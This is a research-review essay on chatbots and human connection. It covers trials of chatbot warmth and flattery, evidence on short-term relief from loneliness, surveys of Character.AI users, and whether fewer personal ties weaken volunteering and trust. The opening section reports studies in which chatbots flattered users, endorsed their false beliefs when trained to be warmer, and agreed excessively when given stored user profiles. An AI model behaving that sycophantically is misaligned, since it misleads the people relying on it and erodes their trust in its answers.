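The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best reason to think that making chatbots less agreeable would help. A neutral chatbot left people more satisfied with their social lives than one that agreed with them, and the effect was no larger among people with weaker social ties. But the researchers chose topics on which users were likely to need some disagreement, so flattery may matter less in everyday conversations about recipes or work.

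Flattery and warmth are different traits, and making an effusive chatbot slightly less warm might make it more attractive. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the moderately warm version most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway from the neutral setting to this most appealing one. To reduce attachment, a company would have to make its chatbot noticeably more reserved. Users in the trial came to like a more reserved chatbot better over time and found it just as helpful.

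Companies may not discover this if they train models on people's reactions to single conversations, because warm chatbots have their biggest advantage on the first day. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Offering a choice of personalities would leave many people with a flattering chatbot, although this experiment can't show whether they would still prefer it after a month.

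Designers may also find it hard to remove flattery without losing other features people want. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that a stored profile of the user also increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models.

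Memory does not seem to make people keener on chatbots in every respect. *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, found that participants became more accepting of people seeking care and friendship from AI, but those whose chatbot had a memory ended up slightly less accepting of AI advice and care than the control group. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had little effect. These results weaken the case for Shi and colleagues' proposal that regulators limit what chatbots remember from emotional conversations.

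Shi and colleagues also want chatbots to encourage users to take their worries to a friend, relative or professional. That addresses the problem more directly, because even an honest, reserved chatbot could be the only one Nora tells about her bad day. The researchers have not tested whether such prompts work, and users might ignore them. California's SB 243 targets companion products, but the shift in preferences that worries Shi and colleagues occurred among people using ordinary ChatGPT.

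AI may also reduce human contact by giving people help they would otherwise ask others for, and changing a chatbot's manner would do little about that. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI saw more of others, perhaps because they had to ask for help again. If so, they would have had as little need to ask other people with a blunter ChatGPT as with a flattering one.

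## Whether chatbots relieve or deepen loneliness, and for whom

A friendly chatbot can make people feel less lonely within fifteen minutes. In most trials lasting two to four weeks, however, this relief has not built up. In a year-long survey, people who increased their social use of chatbots later reported slightly more emotional isolation. A large survey of Character.AI users gives little support to some researchers' view that chatbots help people who already have friends and harm people who are isolated, though that view may still be true.

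### How common loneliness is

About one person in six worldwide is lonely, according to WHO's commission on social connection. Rates are highest among teenagers. About 24% of people in low-income countries report feeling lonely, compared with about 11% in high-income countries. Health Policy Watch's *Loneliness, Social Isolation Linked to 871,000 Annual Deaths, WHO Finds* reports that the commission suggested poverty may explain the difference, because it can exclude people from social life and push them to migrate away from those they know. The main experiments on chatbots and loneliness took place in Britain and North America, so we know little about how chatbots affect loneliness where it is most common.

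Estimates of loneliness vary widely with the question asked and the cutoff used. Some studies put chronic loneliness in the United States at 30% to 60%, several times WHO's figure for high-income countries.

WHO's estimate doesn't show whether loneliness is rising, because it covers 2014 to 2023 as a single period (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Evidence that people have less support and conversation is stronger. Mexico Business News' *Loneliness Poses Growing Health, Economic Risks* cites the World Happiness Report, in which 19% of young adults worldwide said in 2023 that they had nobody to rely on, up from roughly 14% in an earlier survey. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of speech samples recorded by devices that over 2,000 people wore. The number of words people spoke daily fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, though they probably typed some of those words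 instead.

The fall in conversation ended before ChatGPT existed, and the fall in support was probably well under way by then. People were therefore already talking to each other less when chatbots arrived, which makes it harder to separate the chatbots' effects from a decline that might have continued without them.

### Relief within fifteen minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues paid Americans recruited online to spend fifteen minutes in one of five ways. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

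| How people spent fifteen minutes | People | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting another person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| Texting a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Texting a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Sitting alone with their thoughts | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by 0.25 standard deviations and the human partner by 0.24. The partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the chatbot matched small talk between strangers, not a conversation with a friend. The groups were small, and based on the published figures, the chatbot's true effect could be anywhere from about six points better than a person's to seven points worse. Its advantage of less than four points over YouTube could easily be due to chance.

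Loneliness fell most among people who mistook the chatbot for a human, but this group is hard to compare with the others. Only 37% of the people the researchers tried to deceive believed the chatbot was human, and the analysis left out the rest. People who were enjoying the conversation may have been more likely to be deceived.

Larger experiments in 2024 gave firmer results. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots built on the same model, GPT-4, but given different instructions. The first was told to be caring and friendly, the second was a formal assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional response, and the third could only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the caring chatbot, about four times the 2.1-point drop with the formal assistant, and didn't change with the third.

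The researchers think the caring chatbot worked mainly because people felt heard. Its users rated it 71 out of 100 on questions such as whether it had put itself in their shoes, compared with 25 for the formal assistant. But people gave these ratings when they reported their loneliness, so a good mood after the conversation might have improved both.

Asking people how lonely they are before giving them a chatbot may also hint at the answer the researchers want. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, and asked about loneliness only afterwards. Loneliness scores averaged 25.6 among people who had used the caring chatbot and 36.9 among those who had used the limited one. This is good evidence that the immediate relief is real.

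### Daily relief that didn't carry over

De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to the caring chatbot for fifteen minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions. They analyzed data from the 314 people in the chatbot group and the 362 in the control group who completed all seven days.

Participants felt less lonely after every daily chat. Over the week, their loneliness scores averaged 36.6 just before chatting and 30.7 just after, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations. But the paper's estimates imply that the control group, which had no chatbot, averaged about 36. The chatbot group was therefore about as lonely before chatting as the control group. If the relief had lasted until the next day, they should have started each chat less lonely than that.

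Loneliness also fell over the week in both groups, at about the same rate. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questionnaire may have felt like someone checking in. Without a control group, researchers could easily have credited the chatbot with that gradual improvement too.

The original paper describes the chatbot as reducing loneliness "over the course of a week". The abstract of the version published in the Journal of Consumer Research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), instead describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

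### Two weeks of texting a chatbot or a fellow student

Psychologists led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia tested whether two weeks of daily chats would produce a more lasting change. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 296 first-semester students each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers measured loneliness before the trial and on day fifteen.

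According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other. It fell by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam, the same as among those who kept a journal. Students in both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day, so the number of messages is unlikely to explain the difference.

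Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but this didn't make them less lonely two weeks later. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, yet the chatbot group didn't do best, which suggests that receiving sympathy isn't enough to cure loneliness.

Li suspects that people also need to give support. Students offered more empathy to each other than to Sam, and Li told UBC that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". The experiment didn't test whether giving support was what made students less lonely. Li's idea resembles Putnam's view that people learned reciprocity in clubs.

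A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend, introduce you to other people or invite you to a study group. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness than talking to an AI chatbot*, reports that a third of the students paired with a person exchanged contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot with an introduction to someone on the same campus, which is a harder test for the chatbot than a comparison with an anonymous stranger.

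With about a hundred students in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a reduction in loneliness half that size. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that companion chatbots might still be valuable for more isolated people who have fewer chances to meet others, such as some older adults.

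Other trials also found little lasting effect. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who used Replika for three weeks were no more or less lonely than people who played word games. Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference in social health between users of warmer and colder chatbots after four weeks. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI, loneliness fell slightly, but most of those people had been using it for tasks.

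### A year of ordinary use

Dunn and Dunigan Folk followed people who used chatbots as they liked. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that their survey included 2,149 adults, half of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, including conversation, company and advice on life decisions. Each time, between 26% and 30% had done so, and average use didn't change significantly over the year.

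The results depend on how the researchers measured loneliness. In one question, they asked people how emotionally isolated from others they had felt over the previous four months. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more at the next survey, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated at the following survey. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

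The researchers also used a broader measure of social connection, which tends to change less over time. On that measure, feeling less connected predicted using chatbots more, but not the reverse. Dunn explains that a few months of chatbot use might affect how isolated someone feels without changing their whole view of their social life. The result for emotional isolation could also be a fluke, since the analysis was exploratory and the finding relies on a single question.

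Something else in people's lives might also have increased both their chatbot use and their loneliness. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving house, breaking up with a partner and becoming a parent. People who had been through a break-up later felt less connected, but none of the events predicted an increase in chatbot use. Such events are therefore less likely to explain the link, though a slower change, such as a friendship fading or the onset of depression, still could.

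Only 979 people, fewer than half of participants, answered all four surveys. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn urge caution about drawing strong conclusions. Folk told 404 Media that the results are consistent with a "spiral" of loneliness and chatbot use but don't establish one.

### How brief relief could lead to no change, or to harm

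These findings would all make sense if chatbots eased the feeling of loneliness for a few hours without changing its cause. Suppose Nora scores 7 on the loneliness scale every evening, drops to 6 after talking to a chatbot, and is back at 7 by the next evening. De Freitas and colleagues would record an improvement every day, but Li's team, measuring two weeks later, would find none. If she had been texting a new colleague instead, she might have had lunch with him by then and scored 6 all day.

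Nora's loneliness after a year depends on how she would otherwise have spent those evenings. If she would have watched television, her loneliness stays at 7 and she has had some pleasant conversations. If the chatbot eased her loneliness enough that she stopped ringing her sister, it might slowly rise to 7.5. An average across many people like her could show a small increase in loneliness even if most of them came to no harm.

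Experiments provide good evidence that chatbots briefly relieve loneliness. They provide some evidence that chatbots have no long-term benefit, but the trials could have missed a small one. Heavier chatbot use was linked to feeling slightly more isolated over a year, but this is still only a correlation. Folk and Dunn also didn't measure whether people who used chatbots more had given up time with others, so it's harder to know whether lost contact was why they felt more isolated.

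### Character.AI users who want company

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,131 American Character.AI users, has attracted more alarming headlines. It found that the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had lower wellbeing than other users. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, is a later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, the 2025 paper that found weak evidence of selection. It also recruited people in the same way as the year-long Character.AI surveys and probably shares many of their participants, so these papers are not independent evidence.

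Among people who used chatbots equally intensively, the gap in wellbeing was 0.48, with a margin of error from 0.25 to 0.70. This appears to be in points on the wellbeing scale, which combined loneliness with life satisfaction, mood, social support and belonging. When the researchers instead compared people with similar numbers of close friends and relatives, without adjusting for intensity of use, the gap was 0.22 and only just statistically significant.

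The companionship category is also broader than it sounds. Its wording, in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, covers people who used chatbots "to strengthen social interactions with other people", so some of those 130 people might have been using a chatbot to help them talk to their friends.

The researchers also looked for companionship in how people described their chatbots and in conversations that 237 participants shared. Companionship was much more common by these measures. About 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner", and nearly 93% of those who shared chats had at least one companionable conversation. Both measures were again associated with lower wellbeing, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on the wording of one question. But lonely or unhappy people may be more likely to look for company, and a single survey can't show whether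 the low wellbeing or the companionship came first.

Zhang and colleagues report that the association was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively. Among users with other motives, each standard deviation of additional intensity went with wellbeing that was 0.30 points higher. Among those who mainly wanted company, the estimates imply almost no relationship between intensity and wellbeing (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Heavier users in this group were no worse off than lighter users, but they lacked the benefit that seemed to go with heavy use for everyone else.

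Among people who mainly wanted company, those more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots had lower wellbeing, by about 0.30 points for each standard deviation in willingness to disclose. Some of the conversations they shared were about trauma or suicidal thoughts, so it's plausible that severe distress led people both to confide and to report low wellbeing. Neither this pattern nor the one for intensity was statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship use from people's descriptions of their chatbots.

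Almost 60% of the users were in a romantic relationship, and single users were slightly less likely than others to say they mainly wanted company. These findings do not fit the image of the lonely single person with an AI partner.

### Whether the connected gain and the isolated lose

In September 2026, researchers in Singapore argued in Nature Human Behaviour that AI companions could widen the gap between people with strong relationships and people without them. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarises their paper, "How AI companions could deepen social inequality". Someone with friends might use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation or to calm down while waiting for a friend to be free, while someone without friends might use it in place of people, get less practice with them and find it even harder to make friends. The researchers call this loss of practice social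 deskilling.

The paper organises existing evidence and presents no new experiment. Part of its case is plausible. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Dunn and two colleagues in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who used AI to prepare for the conversation were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. Only someone who has a person to talk to can benefit in this way. The earlier findings on Pittsburgh internet users and vocational students also suggest that sociable or well-supported people gain more from a new technology.

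But selection could make chatbots seem to affect isolated and well-connected people differently even if they have no effect on either group. Suppose isolated people average 7 on Nora's loneliness scale, well-connected people average 4, and chatbots change neither average. A survey would still find that people who use a chatbot in place of friends are much lonelier than those who use one alongside friends, because the first group would be mostly isolated people.

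To find out whether chatbots widen this gap, researchers need to compare each kind of user with similar people who don't use chatbots. If isolated users averaged 7.5 and isolated non-users 7, while connected users averaged 3.5 and connected non-users 4, the gap would be four points among users and three among non-users. That would support the argument, although users and non-users might still differ in other ways.

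The Character.AI survey included only users, but it allows a rough test of whether wanting company from a chatbot is worse for isolated people. If it is, the wellbeing gap between people who mainly want company and other users should be larger among those with few close friends and relatives. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the gap, and a statistical comparison favoured the model with no difference by about 6.5 to 1. Only about 130 people mainly wanted company, so the estimate is imprecise, and the gap could still be moderately larger among isolated people.

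The results for intensity of chatbot use are even less favourable to the argument. The table shows the differences in wellbeing implied by the paper's estimates, compared with someone who has an average number of close ties and average intensity of use. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average.

| | Low chatbot intensity | High chatbot intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Few close friends and relatives | −0.87 | −0.15 |
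| Many close friends and relatives | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Isolated people who used chatbots intensively had higher wellbeing than isolated people who used them less, and the difference was smaller among well-connected people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends, because the wellbeing gap between connected and isolated people was 1.24 points among lighter users but 0.80 among intensive users. But the gap is smaller among intensive users because the isolated people in that group scored much higher, not because the connected people scored lower. Chatbots may not have caused any of these differences. The intensity scale includes questions about pride and attachment, and cheerful people may give higher answers to both those and the wellbeing questions.

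These estimates don't fit the account in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which links intense use among people with small social networks to poor wellbeing. Isolated users had low wellbeing overall, but the shortfall was smaller among those who used chatbots intensively.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) does more to address selection. The researchers matched people who had started using AI companions with similar people who had not, and compared how the language in their social media posts changed. Users came to express more loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but also wrote more about other people. Matching accounts for differences that show up in earlier posts, but not for a crisis that began just before someone downloaded the app. People may also write more openly about loneliness once they find others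 online who do the same. The researchers also interviewed users, and the published version, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), reports that the companions gave people emotional validation and a way to rehearse social situations, but also carried risks of over-reliance and withdrawal.

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) also found that users differed widely, with some gaining social confidence and others at risk of becoming more isolated. How much people used chatbots did not directly predict their loneliness, but their personality and the size of their social network did. We would expect this if people's circumstances mattered more than the chatbot, though it doesn't rule out a chatbot making those circumstances worse.

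The most direct evidence on very lonely people points to a benefit. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a randomised experiment with 120 severely lonely college students. The Replika group followed a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments, and the researchers concluded that this eased their loneliness. Such a plan is closer to guided support than to typical use of a companion app, so the experiment doesn't show how severely lonely people fare when they use one as they please.

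Dunn and Cathy Fang, who led the four-week ChatGPT trial, both regard that as an open and urgent question. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Fang would like to recruit people who are already severely lonely or depressed, and thinks future studies could include a group that uses no AI. Such a trial could show whether chatbot use harms isolated people more than it harms others, which surveys cannot show when the people surveyed chose to use chatbots.

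## Whether fewer personal ties would weaken civic institutions

None of the trials and surveys of chatbot users discussed so far measured association membership, volunteering, voting or trust in strangers. The claim that chatbots will weaken civic institutions therefore relies on older evidence about how personal ties affect civic life, and that evidence is too weak to support the claim. In England, the regions where people talk most to their neighbours aren't always those where they volunteer most. In Britain, broadband reduced civic participation without detectably reducing friendship.

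### What had already fallen before chatbots

Europeans had been seeing less of their friends for over a decade when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the OECD's *Trends in social connections*, the share of people in 21 European countries who met friends every day fell from 21% in 2006 to 16% in 2015 and 12% in 2022. Among people aged 16 to 24, it fell from 53% in 2006 to 44% in 2015, then by another eight points by 2022. Older groups partly made up for this by phoning and messaging friends more often after 2015, but young people didn't.

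American time diaries show a similar decline. Pandey (2026) reports in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* that average time spent socialising fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day over twenty years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among 15- to 24-year-olds.

Civic life changed less steadily. The table uses official surveys of volunteering and membership, and trust figures compiled in Pew's *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter et al., 2025).

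| Measure | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who say most people can be trusted | 46% (1972), 34% (2018) | 34% (2023–24) |
| Americans who volunteered through an organisation in the past year | 30% (2019), 23% (2021) | 28% (2023) |
| Americans who belonged to an organisation | About 27% (before the pandemic) | About 25% (2023) |
| People in England who volunteered through a group at least monthly | 23% (2019/20), 17% (2020/21) | 16% (2023/24), 18% (2025/26) |

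Volunteering fell most sharply during the pandemic and has partly recovered in the years since ChatGPT appeared. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) called the American rebound the largest since its records began in 2002. Membership recovered more slowly. AmeriCorps (2025), the federal agency for volunteering, estimated that 62.9 million Americans belonged to an organisation in 2023, a rate still two percentage points below the level before the pandemic. The recovery in volunteering was also weaker than the headline rate suggests, because the hours each volunteer gave kept falling, according to PHENND's *U.S. Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Research Tracks Virtual Volunteering for First Time*.

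England's figures can be read in two ways. Grotz (2025), in *Volunteering Levels in England remain at historic low*, argued that the fall in volunteering was part of a continuing trend and not just a break caused by Covid. The official *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026) then showed a small rise. It also showed that wider civic engagement, which includes signing petitions, answering consultations and serving as a school governor, rose from 41% to 46% in a year. That returned it towards the top of its range since 2018/19, which was 41% to 48%.

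Trust shows no clear break after 2022 either. A Marquette University poll, reported by the Badger Institute, found that general trust among Americans fell by four points between 2021 and 2025, to 51%. Pew's share was much lower, at 34%, so the polls are useful for tracking changes over time but their levels shouldn't be compared with each other. The *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* found that the share of people in England who said many of their neighbours could be trusted fell from 40% to 38% in the year to 2025/26. Trust in neighbours can change while trust in strangers stays the same.

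These trends can't show whether chatbots have done any harm. Even if the 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship had volunteered at the average rate and then all stopped, the national rate would have fallen only from 28.3% to 27.2%, whereas the pandemic moved it by almost seven points. A smaller, more realistic effect couldn't be distinguished from the effects of other changes, such as the Trump administration's deep cuts to AmeriCorps in 2025, which left charities short of workers and money, according to *Points of Light to unveil new strategy* (Gamboa, 2026).

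The Census Bureau and AmeriCorps released the results of their 2025 survey on 1 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026) describes what the survey covers but gives no rates. Pollard (2025) reports in *The nation's 250th anniversary arrives with a call for year-round community service* that a smaller poll for the Associated Press found that 28% of Americans had volunteered for a charity in 2025. If that poll is roughly comparable to the Census Bureau and AmeriCorps survey, volunteering had hardly changed since 2023.

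### Other explanations of civic decline

Generational change is the best-supported explanation, at least for declining trust. Silver and colleagues report that each recent generation of Americans has been less trusting than the one before. They also surveyed more than 4,000 people in 2020 and again in 2025, and found that 14% came to trust most people while 11% stopped doing so. If individuals became slightly more trusting on balance, a long-run decline is more likely to come from younger people replacing older ones than from people changing their minds.

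But television, smartphones and housing costs could each have made the generations differ, and chatbots might shape the next generation. If they do, the damage to institutions could take decades to appear, since today's teenagers won't run many parish councils until the 2050s.

Long working hours and commuting leave less time for meetings. In his 2000 book, Putnam estimated that each extra ten minutes of daily commuting cut involvement in community affairs by about a tenth. He attributed roughly a tenth of the overall decline to suburban sprawl and another tenth to pressure of time and money. These estimates compare people who chose where to live and work. Putnam also found that people with long working hours spent no less time on organisations. If commuting were a major cause, the spread of working from home should have increased involvement, but American volunteering was still below its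 earlier level in 2023, though the pandemic had disrupted many organisations.

Work can also affect civic life by leading people to move. *Did Industrialization Destroy Social Capital in Indonesia?* (2003) compared districts between 1985 and 1997. Rapidly industrialising districts gained on most measures of social capital. Neighbouring districts, which lost many people to migration, ended up with significantly fewer community credit cooperatives, and village elders there reported less mutual help. The people who left may have joined new groups where they settled, so a decline in one place can overstate the loss for the country.

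Inequality and poverty are plausible causes too. Silver and colleagues found that Americans who didn't live comfortably were more likely to lose trust between 2020 and 2025, even after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. The middle class's share of American household income has also fallen in almost every decade since 1970, while trust declined. But two trends can run in parallel for fifty years without one causing the other, and Silver and colleagues don't claim that inequality, polarisation or any other shift they list caused the decline.

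In England in 2025/26, 23% of people in higher managerial and professional jobs volunteered through a group every month, compared with 12% of people in routine and manual jobs. Yet the two groups were almost equally likely to chat to their neighbours each month (69% and 67%), so a lack of neighbours to talk to doesn't seem to explain the class gap in volunteering. Shift work, the cost of taking part and not being asked are more likely explanations.

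Another explanation is that the organisations themselves changed. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that professionally run groups had displaced national associations with local branches. A group with paid staff and a mailing list needs donors more than people at meetings. The American Association of Retired Persons, with its millions of members who only paid dues, fits this description. Her argument also fits the gap between giving and belonging. Almost 49% of Americans gave more than $25 to a non-political group in the year to September 2023, while only about a quarter belonged to any organisation. If Skocpol is right, people with plenty of friends would also have dropped out, because there were fewer branches left to attend.

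Religion overlaps with several of these explanations. In England, 23% of Christians volunteered through a group every month, compared with 15% of people with no religion. Congregations give people regular meetings, jobs to do and someone who asks them to help. But people with no religion are also younger on average. Congregations are also civic institutions themselves, so their decline is part of what needs explaining.

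### Whether lonely people take less part

According to an OECD overview, social connections have far-reaching effects on civic engagement. Some effect is likely, since many people join a group because a friend invites them. It is less clear whether someone who loses a few hours a week with friends would then leave a club or stop volunteering.

Differences between age groups in England give some support to the idea that people with fewer personal ties take less part in civic life. People over 75 are the most likely to chat to their neighbours at least monthly (85%), and 24% of them volunteer through a group every month. Among people aged 25 to 34, the figures are 55% and 12%. But retired people also have more free time and have usually lived in one place for longer, which could explain both differences. People aged 16 to 24 don't fit the pattern. Only 45% of them chat to their neighbours at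 least monthly, yet they are more likely than average to give unpaid help to people outside their family.

Regions fit it even less well.

| Area | Chat to neighbours at least monthly | Took part in civic engagement in the past year | Volunteer through a group at least monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| South West | 72% | 49% | 21% |
| North East | 71% | 40% | 14% |
| London | 62% | 50% | 17% |
| England | 69% | 46% | 18% |

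People in the North East are more neighbourly than Londoners but less likely to volunteer through a group and much less likely to take part in civic life. Differences in jobs and income probably explain some of this, and Londoners may also see many friends who live in other parts of the city. Even so, if civic participation depended mainly on everyday contact, we would expect the two to correlate more closely.

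These comparisons use contact with neighbours because the survey's reports on civic life don't break participation down by loneliness. Feeling lonely could have a different effect from having few contacts. A lonely person has a reason to join a choir that someone content alone lacks, but may also be too low or anxious to walk into a room of strangers.

Even a strong correlation between loneliness and civic participation would not show which one causes the other. Suppose Nora left her choir when it moved to a night she worked, and became lonely because the choir was where she saw most of her friends. Someone reading her survey answers would see a lonely woman who belongs to no groups, and could easily conclude that loneliness had kept her away. Depression or a shortage of money could also cause both loneliness and low participation. If people become lonely because they leave groups, easing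 their loneliness with a chatbot would not bring them back, but the chatbot would not have caused their absence either.

The pandemic was the closest thing to a test of this, because it cut people's contact whether they wanted it or not. In England, the share volunteering through a group every month fell from 23% to 17% in a year. But lockdowns also closed halls and suspended meetings, so the fall doesn't show that isolated people lost interest. Meanwhile, the share informally helping someone outside their family each month rose to 33% in 2020/21, before falling to about 25% by 2023/24. Many people who could rarely see their friends still did a neighbour's shopping, presumably because the need was obvious.

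Trust may also connect personal ties to institutions. Silver and colleagues found that 82% of Americans who trust most people would take in a neighbour's post or water their plants, compared with 67% of those who don't. Trust was only modestly linked to attending community meetings or working with others on local problems. So even if chatbots made people less trusting, attendance at meetings might not fall by much, though favours between neighbours might decline more.

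### The nearest measure in chatbot research

The item closest to civic life in the Character.AI surveys was the statement "I feel a sense of belonging in my community". Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, and Zhang and colleagues averaged that rating with five others, on matters such as loneliness and life satisfaction, to produce a wellbeing score. They reported how chatbot use related to that score but not how it related to belonging.

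The average answer on belonging was 4.50 in the first survey and 3.82 a year later, the largest fall of the six items. But the first average covers 1,182 people, and the second covers only the 439 who came back. People with higher wellbeing were less likely to return, which would lower the second average even if nobody's answer had changed. The study also had no comparison group of people who didn't use Character.AI.

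A question about belonging is a poor substitute for a question about membership. Someone might feel they belong to a community of Character.AI fans without ever having met another member. In England, people in the North East are more likely than Londoners to feel they belong to their neighbourhood (64% against 58%), but they take less part in civic life. Answers can also swing for reasons nobody has explained. According to Research Live's *UK public more at home in local areas, ONS data shows* (2026), one official British measure of neighbourhood belonging rose from 53.3% in June 2025 to 63.6% in April 2026. The English survey, which covered part of the same period, found a one-point fall.

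Guingrich and Graziano's small Replika trial also asked about belonging to a community, but only as part of its broader measure of social health.

These studies would have been much more useful if they had asked whether participants belonged to a club, how often they attended and whether they thought most people could be trusted. Surveys have asked such questions for decades. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $10 to complete the second survey, and these three questions would have added about a minute. The omission is understandable, since most of these researchers study psychology or computing and set out to learn whether chatbots harm their users. But even strong findings on personal ties can't by themselves establish a civic effect.

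### An estimate borrowed from Java

Without direct evidence, we can only borrow an estimate from another technology. Olken estimated that each extra hour of television or radio in Java reduced time in group meetings by about 0.15 hours. In the United States, 4% of adults told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship. If each of them talked to a chatbot for an hour a day, and chatbots had the same effect, each user would lose about 55 hours of meetings a year (365 × 0.15). Averaged over all adults, the loss would be about 2.2 hours a year each (55 × 0.04).

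Losing 55 hours a year would be a lot for one user. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that Americans who did something organisational, civic or religious on a given day in 2025 spent an average of 2.08 hours on it, so the user would miss about 26 such days, or one every two weeks. The Bureau's average across everyone, including people who did none of these activities, was 0.28 hours a day, or about 102 hours a year. A loss of 2.2 hours would be about 2% of that, which is small for the country as a whole.

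Several things could make the estimate too high:

- **Most users probably talk for less than an hour.** Pew counted anyone who ever uses chatbots for companionship. If they averaged ten minutes a day, each would lose about nine hours of meetings a year, and the average adult would lose 22 minutes.
- **Many users have few meetings to miss.** Only about 13% of Americans do anything organisational, civic or religious on a given day (0.28 ÷ 2.08). A man who never goes to meetings can't lose 55 hours of them.
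- **The chatbot may replace television.** Olken measured the effect of extra broadcasting. An hour with a chatbot that would otherwise have gone on a drama series costs a club nothing.
- **The Javanese figure may itself be too high.** The viewing times in Olken's published article imply a loss of just under seven minutes per hour, which would reduce the loss per user to about 42 hours.

Other factors could make the estimate too low. If a chatbot satisfies someone's wish for company, even a short chat might keep them at home all evening. The estimate also leaves out losses to other people, such as three bridge players who can't play because the fourth stayed home. And it covers only companionship use, while about half of American adults use chatbots for some purpose. If asking a chatbot for help replaces asking a neighbour, the effect could spread well beyond the 4%.

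People would have to use chatbots far more for them to take up as much time as television. Americans watch an average of 2 hours and 37 minutes of video a day, according to an industry analysis of official time diaries described by PPC Land (2026). In the example above, chatbots take up an average of 2.4 minutes a day per adult (60 × 0.04), so video takes up about 65 times as much. Even if every adult talked to a chatbot for an hour a day, that would be well under half the time they spend on video.

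A less demanding comparison is one extra television channel in Java, which added 14 minutes of television and radio a day and reduced attendance at meetings by 11%. For chatbots to add an average of 14 minutes a day per adult, about 23% of adults would have to talk to one for an hour a day without cutting back on other screens. That is almost six times the share who now use chatbots for companionship at all, though a generation that grows up with them could conceivably reach that level.

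The Javanese rate also gives an implausible answer when applied to all American viewing. If each hour of video displaced 0.15 hours of meetings, the average American would lose about 143 hours of them a year. Without video, they would spend 245 hours a year on civic and religious activities instead of 102. The rate probably holds only for small additions to an already long day of viewing and listening, which is what Olken measured. An hour of chatting on top of an evening's television might resemble those additions, but applying the rate to a society that replaced most of its leisure with chatbots would be guesswork.

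Institutions don't always get worse when fewer people attend meetings. In the Javanese villages, lower attendance did no detectable harm to the roads. Olken warned that this wasn't a clean test of social capital, because television might have affected how villages were run in other ways, and a benefit from one effect could have hidden harm from another.

### Other ways AI might weaken institutions

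AI could damage institutions without affecting anyone's friendships. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from one another. They focus mainly on the rule of law, universities and the free press, which depend much more on trained staff and accepted procedures than a football club does.

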